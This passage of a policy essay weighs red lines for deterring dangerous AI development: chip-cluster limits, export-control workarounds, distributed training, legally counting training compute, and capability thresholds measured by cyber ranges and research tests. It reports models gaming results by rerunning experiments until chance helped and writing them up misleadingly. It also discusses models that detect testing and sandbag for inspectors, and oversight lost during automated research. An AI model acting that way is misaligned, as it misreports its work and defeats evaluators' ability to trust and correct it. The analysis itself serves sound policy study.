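| 16 | Scher and colleagues | Registration and monitoring |
| 100 | *A Narrow Path* | A license |
| 1,000 | *Keep the Future Human* | A license |
| 10,000 | *A Narrow Path* | A ban |
| 100,000 | *Keep the Future Human* | A ban |

Under the draft treaty, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, move it to a declared site and register its location and chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and go on using them for permitted work, over a network if necessary.

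Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s for several reasons. A smaller cluster could reach 10²² FLOP, where the treaty's monitoring of training starts, but would need years to reach the banned total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual owns that many. A lower limit would be even harder to enforce, since small clusters are difficult to find.

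*But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests a limit of about eight chips, though they don't claim to know that nine would be dangerous. They argue that nobody should try to find out exactly how large a data center can safely be, because a limit set too high would kill everyone, whereas one set too low would hamper a few people with interesting projects. Readers who think extinction is much less likely will find this argument less persuasive, because the same reasoning would justify almost any limit.

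Unlike the other numbers, eight corresponds to a physical unit. H100s commonly come in servers of eight, so the limit amounts to one machine, and inspectors could recognize a second one without measuring anything. This advantage may not last, because Nvidia now also sells a system with 72 newer chips, and a rule of "one machine" would allow far more computing every few years.

Neither eight nor 16 would make sense as a threshold for using force. A treaty can set its threshold that low because its members would require owners to report their chips, and would also open sales records to inspectors and question technicians. Even with these powers, Scher and colleagues sketch a timeline in which officials might register sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, sites of 1,000 by day 10 and sites of 100 by day 100. Registering clusters of 16 would take until the second year, well after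 the treaty's deadline.

A state that has to monitor from outside would do better to set its limit at a cluster size its satellites can detect, 10,000 chips or more. There is a precedent in arms control. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, partly because underground tests were hard to detect. The drawback was that underground testing continued for decades.

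A limit that high would affect existing businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW in 2023, including those that did no AI work. Far fewer would exceed 100,000 H100-equivalents, but Colossus alone has about 200,000 chips. Horinger is currently below that limit, but Epoch expects another building to open there in late December and raise the total to 104,000. A government that had set its limit at 100,000 would have to decide this month whether to threaten Huawei over a building that looks much like the previous three.

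### Stopping earlier, at the chip factory

MIRI's David Abecassis proposed drawing the red line earlier, at chip manufacture or the concentration of chips in data centers, mainly to gain time. If the rival never got the chips, there would be nothing to sabotage, and deterrence would prevent advanced AI development entirely instead of trying to interrupt it near the end.

The supply chain makes this more practical than it sounds. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A secret factory for the best chips is not feasible today. A line on manufacturing also has an advantage over limits on clusters, because a country either has one of these lithography machines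 working or it doesn't. That is closer to one of Schelling's differences in kind than any number of chips could be.

The line would still miss chips that a state buys or already has. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Legal imports could matter more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. It also estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Washington can limit that supply by blocking the sales, which is much safer than threatening a factory. China is in a worse position because the factories that make chips for American AI are mostly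 in Taiwan, and threatening them could start the war that both sides have spent decades trying to avoid.

Abecassis accepts a delay to some of AI's other benefits, which would affect many more people than a limit on clusters would. Few individuals own nine H100s, but many use chatbots, translation and medical software that run on such chips. If production stopped, these services would become scarcer or more expensive, including in countries that had never tried to build anything dangerous.

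The draft treaty tries to reduce this cost by letting factories continue wherever inspectors can track each chip from production to a monitored site. Scher and colleagues also considered having governments dismantle the existing chips and the factories, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this to keep the safe uses of existing models, and accepted that a country with its chips intact could break out much faster.

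### How chipmakers met a numerical limit

Governments have already tried limiting AI hardware by number, through export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that reached both a threshold for computing speed and a threshold of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The speed of data exchange matters because large training runs need thousands of chips to work together.

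Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. Within weeks the company offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, and its engineers adapted their software to the slower connections.

In October 2023 the department removed the threshold for data exchange. The new rule used performance per unit of chip area and total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold for total performance was 4,800, and an H100 or H800 scores almost 16,000. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400. It computes at about 15 percent of the H100's speed but has more memory, so it is poor for training but quite good for inference.

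Nvidia broke no rules. It found the threshold that was easiest to satisfy and redesigned its product accordingly, as companies normally do. A state facing a red line on hardware would probably do the same. The first rule was precise and easy to check, but it was incomplete because its drafters assumed that a chip with slow connections would be of little use for training.

The regulators took a year to close the gap, and the H800s sold in the meantime stayed in China. This was an embarrassment for an export control, but a government that had threatened force over the first rule would have had to either tolerate the H800 or punish a rival for obeying the rule. Combining several measurements from the start would make a rule harder to work around, as the combined limits on Iran's centrifuges, uranium stockpile and enrichment level did.

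### Training one model at many sites

Limits on site size rest on the assumption that a large training run needs one large site. In ordinary training, each chip works on part of a batch of data and calculates small corrections to the weights. The chips then combine their corrections before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that the chips do this several times a second, so they need very fast connections, and developers put them in one place.

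In distributed training, each site works by itself for longer and exchanges results with the others less often, so the sites can be far apart and use slower connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two forms, one in which a large company links several of its own data centers and one in which many small participants pool their chips over the internet.

The largest pooled training runs in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth as many as the largest models of the time. The computing used in the largest pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in the largest conventional runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends held, the gap would close in about five and a half years.

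Epoch doubts that they will hold, mainly because small participants would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A network as valuable as Bitcoin's could manage about 3 × 10²⁷. From these comparisons, Epoch thinks the networks of late 2025 could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000 but will probably not catch up with the largest runs this decade.

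Splitting chips into separate groups also makes them less efficient. In one set of experiments, going from one group to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing. Epoch extrapolates that 10,000 groups might need six times as much computing to match a single site, though nobody has tried it at that scale.

How much pooled training matters depends on where the limit is set. At the end of 2025, it was far from reaching 10²⁶ operations but close to reaching 10²⁴. The largest active network that Epoch found was completing 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, a rate that would reach 10²⁴ in about 13 days. The draft treaty covers this case by treating chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are. That makes the rule more complete, but satellite images cannot show which chips are working together.

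A government or a large company has the simpler option of linking big sites it already owns. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft and Google are building connected data centers of a gigawatt or more each. Its *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a single training run could use 10 GW across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. Epoch AI expects developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts before they turn to this method, so it may spread slowly.

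Linking sites in this way would not hide them, because each would still be among the largest buildings in its region. But a state could keep every site at 90,000 chips, obey a limit of 100,000 per site and still train a model on a million chips by linking them. A limit on the total number of chips at a country's large sites would cover this case, and satellites and sales records could support a rough estimate of that total. It would also restrict the country's whole AI industry, however, so a rival would have much more reason to resist it than a limit on a single building.

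## Choosing a measure: what the system can do

Governments fear AI systems with dangerous abilities, and counts of operations or chips are only proxies for those abilities. A capability milestone is defined by the ability itself. It would cover a system that got its abilities from better methods, as DeepSeek-R1 did, or one that a developer trained across a dozen modest sites, but it would not cover a huge data center that only serves chatbots. It also would not need to be revised each year as training becomes more efficient.

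The drawback of measuring what a system can do is that someone has to test it or watch it work, and by then it already exists.

### The candidates

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats automated research, cyberattack and virology as the critical capabilities. Virology is the least suited to deterrence between states, because a great power already employs virologists and its rivals have little reason to fear that a model will teach it the subject. The danger comes mostly from terrorists or amateurs who get hold of a model, so states would have to deter each other from releasing one carelessly. Testing is also indirect, because nobody can ask volunteers to build a weapon. Testers compare the model's answers about laboratory work with those of experts and estimate how far a beginner would get with its help. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could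 no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with such weapons, though it had not determined that the model had done so. That uncertainty was a good enough reason to add safeguards, but a government would find it much harder to justify an airstrike on the same grounds.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines has a longer list. More than 200 prominent people signed this appeal, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, for governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not done so. The list mixes uses of AI, such as mass surveillance and control of nuclear weapons, with abilities, such as a system copying itself without permission. The signatories wanted a treaty, and many of their examples concern what a government does with AI at home, which a rival can hardly expect to stop by threatening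 data centers.

### Research without people

The strongest candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish it from today's AI-assisted research. They think sabotage would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were engineering the next generation entirely by themselves.

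This has some of the appeal that Schelling found in "no gas", because research without people differs in kind from research with a lot of automated help. Outsiders could also understand the reason for the line. Hendrycks and Khoja expect little human oversight during a recursion, so even the developing state's allies would worry about a loss of control.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think a recursion would leave time to respond. They write that most projections have it taking months to years to produce superintelligence. Rivals could find out about it because security at most AI companies is lax. If the recursion proved too close to superintelligence to serve as a line, states could use the inspections they had set up by then to enforce an earlier one. But they reject "AGI" as a threshold, calling it vacuous and saying it would not shape a rival's expectations.

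In MIRI's critique of MAIM, Abecassis had already objected that this trigger comes about as late as possible and has no visible start because AI's help to researchers grows smoothly. Moving the line back to the ability to automate research would not help much, since ordinary work on models that write code can also produce that ability. To detect it, foreign spies would have to rely on the private opinions of developers who are themselves unsure.

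The word "fully" also creates a loophole. A company could keep ten people to approve experiments that AI systems design, run and interpret. The research would still formally count as AI-assisted, but it would move almost as fast as a recursion.

### Automated research in 2026

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of the research. The best evidence on how much this speeds up progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic allowed METR to study its work from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of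 the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Abecassis predicted that kind of large speedup with no clear starting date, and it is also hard to measure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Spies wouldn't be bound by the redactions, but they would face the same ambiguity. If invited experts cannot tell a speedup of 1.3 from one of 3, a foreign government probably can't either.

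Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured more closely the part of research that involves choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. They set eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test described each experiment in words, and a separate AI system, the same one every time, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best of their attempts on each problem as the standard.

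The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as that standard to reach the same score. Its efficiency was 2.3 times the experts', with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, scored 1.68 on the seven problems it attempted, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81. If the line had been "better than human experts at choosing experiments", Opus 5.5 would have crossed it, but the result for Fable 5.1 would have been inconclusive.

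Only one of Jaffe and Sherburn's two measures shows the models' progress suddenly speeding up. Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. The quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing it took, doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Two governments could therefore look at the same experiments and disagree about whether progress had sped up.

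Other tests suggest that people still do work the models can't. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published. The better model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains after an adjustment for its slower training. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and wrote up the results misleadingly. In November, METR had models design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

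These results are more consistent than they seem. The problems in TasteVal give quick feedback and have a clear score, and the models did worse where they had to carry out a whole project or judge what was worth doing. Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right that full automation would be a further step. But companies are approaching it gradually, and the last human contributions to disappear may be judgments that outsiders wouldn't see. The evidence is not enough to determine how long a recursion would last. In a calculation they call naive, Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent trend into an existing forecasting model, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

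### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies have already written capability thresholds for their own use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

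By the second test, Anthropic would have been well short of the line in October, since even the top of METR's range was a threefold speedup. The test would be awkward to borrow, though, because it takes several months to meet, and Hendrycks and Khoja's lower estimate for an entire recursion is also a matter of months. The developer might confirm that it had crossed the line only when little time was left to stop the recursion.

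A company also largely judges its own compliance. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and considered whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, but did not try to verify whether it had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Crossing these thresholds has mild consequences compared with the threats used in deterrence. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". It rates GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, and still offers GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, with safeguards. A foreign government that treated "Critical" as a trigger for force would therefore be threatening to attack over a model that the public can already use.

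### Eight months of cyber tests

Independent testers have followed models' ability to carry out cyberattacks more closely than any other ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges and lets models try to take them over. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

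Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so in April 2026. A newer version did better, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on the institute's hardest range so far.

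| Reported | Model | Range | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

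Designers planted weaknesses in earlier ranges for the models to find. Zero Energy has no planted weaknesses, and its design went through a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The models therefore had to find their own way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now.

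Suppose a government had drawn its line at an AI system that can take over a company's network unaided. People using the same wording and the same published results would disagree about when the line was crossed. Some officials would date the crossing to April. Others would object that The Last Ones is small and weakly defended, and date it to December. A lawyer for the developing state could argue that nobody has crossed it yet, because no security team was watching Zero Energy and a setup error gave the models a head start.

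The results also give little support to the idea that a government could watch a rival approach the line and issue warnings before it got there. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, while GPT-6 Astra completed it in every run it finished. A government that counted only successes would have seen no sign of the ability until it was fully developed.

### What a tester needs

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which takes the developer's cooperation. METR also tested Opus 5.5 under an agreement with Anthropic, using the model through the company's servers for ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before METR signed off on it.

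A rival state has no such arrangement. It could buy access to the public version, but that version refuses many requests. OpenAI reports that Astra turned down 91.5 percent of requests in tests where people try to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A foreign tester would learn more about the model's safeguards than about its abilities, and could mistake the newer, more dangerous model for the weaker one.

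A state's spies might steal the model's weights and test a copy at home. That would give the state good evidence, but not evidence it could easily show to others.

Models with published weights are an exception, because anyone can download them and their safeguards are easy to bypass. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI has tested several, including the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they trail the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months. The United States can therefore measure many of the models China publishes without asking, while China cannot do the same with the strongest American models. But a state secretly seeking dominance would not publish the weights of the models it was relying on.

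### Why the score moves

Even a cooperative test measures the model only as it is that day, and better prompts, new tools or further training can raise its score later. The newer version of Mythos Preview went from three successes on The Last Ones to six in about a month. Ten attempts are too few to rule out luck, but if the gain was real, a model that was below a line when inspectors left could cross it before they published their findings.

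Refusals complicate this further. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight problems in TasteVal, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data. If they had counted the refusals as failures, both models would have looked less capable.

Whether a system crosses a red line can depend as much on the choice of test as on the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but 39 percent on a version limited to flaws from the previous three months, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* points out. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the company's own tests on real software and hardware, in which the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the testers'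 difficulty ratings are an uncertain guide to what a model will find difficult. Two models from one company have crossed a line at Zero Energy, while a line at "elite" would still be uncrossed.

Research ability is similarly hard to measure. Anthropic's TASTE test uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Models did worse than people on TASTE, which rewards agreement with human opinion, but the best model beat the experts on TasteVal, which rewards experiments that work.

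Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which may distort the result. They may behave more cautiously than they would in use, or deliberately do worse. This matters more for a red line than for ordinary safety testing, because a state developing a model would have good reason to train it to underperform when inspectors were present.

Testers can only test the models a company gives them, and the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. A company could run an intelligence recursion entirely on a model it never released, since the researchers it would replace are its own employees. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that even those models' research abilities were getting harder to measure.

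### How capability lines score

On Altman and Miller's four weaknesses, the three candidates compare as follows:

| Weakness | Automated research | Cyberattack | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Mild: research without people differs in kind | Serious: each harder test is one more step | Serious: models help beginners by degrees |
| Imprecise | Serious: "fully" is open to dispute | Serious without a named test | Serious: depends on guesses about beginners |
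| Unverifiable | Severe: the work happens inside a company | Severe until someone publishes the weights | Severe until someone publishes the weights |
| Incomplete | Misses research with token human approval | Misses every other dangerous ability | Misses every other dangerous ability |

Naming one test in advance would make a cyber red line precise. But developers could then train for that test or avoid passing it, and a network that AISI built for research would become a red line, which its designers never intended. The test would also become outdated as models improve. Two models completed Zero Energy, which was AISI's hardest range, in every finished run that the institute reported.

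The candidates also differ in what a strike could achieve after a state crosses the line. A recursion needs a great many chips while it runs, so destroying the data center would at least interrupt it. Skill at cyberattack belongs to a finished model, which is a file that its owner can copy to another building before the strike. The strike would then come too late to remove the skill, and the developing state could use that skill to retaliate.

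The ability would also not stay with one state for long. If models with published weights continue to trail by four to seven months, one of them could match GPT-6 Astra's result on Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027. A government that had threatened force over that ability would then face dozens of countries that had it, most of them simply from downloading the weights.

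## Deciding whether a commercial run has crossed

To apply a limit of 10²⁶ operations, someone has to decide which operations belong to which model. Companies build a commercial model in stages over many months, and the laws that set such limits have different rules for adding up the operations in those stages. A foreign government has to make the same calculation without the company's records.

### Where a run begins and ends

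A training program regularly saves a copy of the weights, so a company can pause a run, move it to other chips or resume it months later. If the model is still improving when the planned run ends, the company can extend it. The next stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the program rewards good answers. Some of the training text may be synthetic, meaning that another model wrote it. After release, the company may update the model several times or distill it into a smaller one.

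Nobody, including the company, can be sure of a run's final total while it is still going. If managers like the results of a run planned at 8 × 10²⁵ operations, they may let it continue to 1.1 × 10²⁶. A spy who stole the project plan would learn only what the company intended when it wrote the plan.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model very broadly. The model starts with its large pre-training run and includes whatever the same company does to it afterward, before or after release.

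### What the laws count

Under the guidelines, a company should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. California's SB 53 is much shorter. It covers the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

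| Computing used for | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Later training by the same company | Counts | Counts |
| Writing private synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Writing synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Testing the model | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Research that only teaches the staff something | Does not count | Not mentioned |
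| Training the larger model used in distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The European Commission also counts the computing used to generate synthetic data that a company rejects. If a model writes 100 samples and the company trains on the best 10, the total includes the computing for all 100. Publicly available synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A company could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

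New York adopted California's definition almost word for word when it amended its RAISE Act, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original act had also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, regardless of the distilled model's own computing total. The amendment removed that clause, the only provision in these laws that dealt directly with distillation, before the act had taken effect. It also removed a requirement that the computing cost more than $100 million.

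Disputes over the count now matter more in Europe because, since August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). As of April, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold itself (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

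### One model, three answers

Suppose a deterring state draws its line at 10²⁶ operations, and a company in the developing state builds a model in four steps. The company pre-trains the model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, uses 2 × 10²⁵ to generate private synthetic data, and spends 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. Some months after releasing the model, it uses another 1.5 × 10²⁵ to update it. The table shows the running total in units of 10²⁵, so the line is at 10.

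| Step | Size | EU method | SB 53, without synthetic data | Pre-training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Synthetic data | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 | **11** | 9 | 6 |
| Update after release | 1.5 | 12.5 | **10.5** | 6 |

Under the EU method, the model crosses the line during reinforcement learning, before anyone outside the company has used it. Under a literal reading of SB 53, it crosses months later, during an update to a product already on sale. If a government counted only pre-training, the model would not cross. The first two answers differ because of synthetic data that a cluster of 100,000 H100s could generate in less than six days.

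Someone could argue that writing the synthetic data was part of California's "original training run", in which case both methods give the same answer. A court could settle this for California, but two rival governments have no such court, and each would prefer a different reading.

Legal duties also depend on what a company plans to do. European companies should estimate their total before they start the large pre-training run, because they must notify regulators if they expect to pass the threshold. A company that expects to stay below it must keep tracking its total for as long as the model exists. SB 53 applies to a developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough computing. If the company in the example had planned its update from the beginning, California would treat it as a frontier developer from the start of training. The same work would bring the company under the law nearly a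 year later if managers thought of the update only after release.

Rules about intentions make sense for a regulator, which can demand a company's internal memos and punish false statements. A state trying to deter a rival would have to infer the rival's intentions, and governments that agree on the facts about a program can still disagree about its purpose, as they did over Iran's nuclear program.

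### When another company does the last step

The computing total is harder to assign when one company modifies another's model. Under the EU guidelines, the company making the modification takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original model did. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this high cutoff spares most developers who adapt existing models. The cutoff is relative because the same modification takes more computing on a larger model. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original total uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

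In the example, a third of the original 11 × 10²⁵ operations is about 3.7 × 10²⁵. If another company had made the update of 1.5 × 10²⁵, it would have had no obligations to the Commission, and the first company's total would have stayed at 11 × 10²⁵. Repeated modifications can add much more. If three companies each added 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations to a model that took 6 × 10²⁵, the total would be 11.4 × 10²⁵, though none of them had added more than a third of the original compute.

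California has the opposite problem. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) thinks SB 53 probably counts the base model's computing against whoever fine-tunes it. Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba publishes. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer. Airbnb might not know this had happened, because Alibaba did not disclose how much computing it used to train Qwen. Leaving out the base model's computing would avoid this, but companies could then sell products close to the frontier with little oversight. Curl suggests counting all the computing but applying the law only to companies with a substantial business in AI development.

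A red line needs to count all the computing used to train a model, whoever did the training, because a rival fears what the model can do and cares little who trained it. But if the rule counted only the total, and an American company published a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a Chinese laboratory would cross the line in its first hour of fine-tuning, even though the American company did almost all the training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues avoids this by setting a separate limit on further training of existing models. This is the better solution, although the two sides would have to agree on a second number.

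Distillation raises the same question. If the company in the example used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to distill its model into a smaller one, including the computing for the larger model's answers, the European Commission would have it report that figure. Curl argues that California may have to count the larger model's training too, because otherwise a developer could train a huge model and sell only the small one. For a red line, this loophole matters more when a developer distills a foreign model, because if both models came from the same country, the larger one would already have crossed.

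A line also has to cover models that nobody sells. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that the EU's law may apply to models that companies never release. Guidelines on the law give the example of a model used internally for work that is essential to a product. A secret government project with no customers would probably not fit that description.

California may soon change its definition. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by January 1, 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law requires the department to consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. No existing method of counting compute does well on that criterion.

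### Splitting the work

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Some customers split a large deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money came from a legal source. Banks must also add together the cash that one customer deposits on the same day, so splitting a deposit within a day doesn't avoid the report.

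A developer could likewise divide a large training run into jobs that each stay below a limit. The remedy is also similar, which is to add up the computing for each model across all jobs, sites and customers. The EU guidelines already do this in part. If a company combines the weights of several models, or starts training from existing weights, it has to include the computing that produced them. A company that trained two models with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each and then merged them would report at least 12 × 10²⁵.

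Detecting a split is harder than forbidding one. A bank knows its customer's name and can see the deposits, but a cloud company sees only the jobs on its own machines, and a customer may use several providers. Jobs that train the same model do have to be connected, though. Either each later job starts from weights that an earlier one produced, or the jobs exchange results while they run, or someone merges their weights at the end. An inspector who could compare the weights at the start and end of each job could link the jobs and add up the computing they used.

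Researchers have made more progress in recognizing training than in linking two training jobs to the same model. Gargiulo and Kulp's power measurements can show whether a chip is training, but not whether a distant chip is training the same model. Network traffic between sites could help in some cases, but not when a developer runs the jobs one after another and carries the weights between sites on a disk.

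Officials could look for warning signs in the sizes of declared runs, much as economists look for tax avoidance by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below the point where a higher tax begins. If many companies declared runs of 9 × 10²⁵ operations and almost none declared 1.1 × 10²⁶, officials would have reason to look more closely. But a company that obeys the limit might also stop just below it, so the pattern wouldn't prove that anyone had split a run.

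### What an outsider can tell

At 40 percent utilization, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 36 days for all four steps of the example. From outside, the site would look busy before, during and after those days. An observer who measured its electricity use well might recognize the pre-training. Generating synthetic data is inference, so it would look much like serving customers, and reinforcement learning mixes inference with training. The observer might count between 6 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have to guess whether the later training was for the same model. The EU method is the most complete of the three, but it depends on counting synthetic data generation, the step outsiders are least likely to notice.

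The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold considers observation the critical weakness of MAIM. Writing in AI Frontiers, he distinguishes two kinds of error. In a false positive, a state takes ordinary work for a bid for dominance and sabotages it. In a false negative, it misses a real bid and wakes up to a rival it can no longer resist. He gives four reasons to expect such errors:

- Computing, chips and data centers may be poor guides to progress. New algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much.
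- Progress may come in bursts, faster than spies can report and governments can decide.
- The work is spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some with several sites.
- Spying can itself provoke a crisis, because an agent who checks on a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

A state that feared sabotage would also have a reason to spread false information that made it seem further behind. Arnold worries most about how a frightened government would act on poor evidence. It could wait for better information or attack at once. If it believes missing a real bid would be fatal, it will lean toward attacking. Its rival can work this out and may decide to strike first.

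Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from any race to build superintelligence, with or without their proposal. States with poor information about each other would be tempted into early or mistaken attacks, and deterrence at least gives them a reason to accept verification. They are right that abolishing a red line would not improve any state's intelligence about its rivals. But a numerical line adds its own difficulty, because once a government has named 10²⁶, an estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁶ puts pressure on it to respond or explain why it hasn't, even if its analysts have little confidence in the estimate.

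### How wide the margin has to be

Suppose the errors in an intelligence agency's estimates of training compute follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. The true total then lies between half and double the estimate about two-thirds of the time. Suppose also that the agency had no reason beforehand to expect one size of run more than another (a flat prior).

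The agency now estimates a run at 7 × 10²⁵ operations. The line at 10²⁶ is 1.43 times higher, and log₂ 1.43 is 0.51, so the line is about half a standard deviation above the estimate. About 30 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so there is about a 30 percent chance that the run has already crossed the line.

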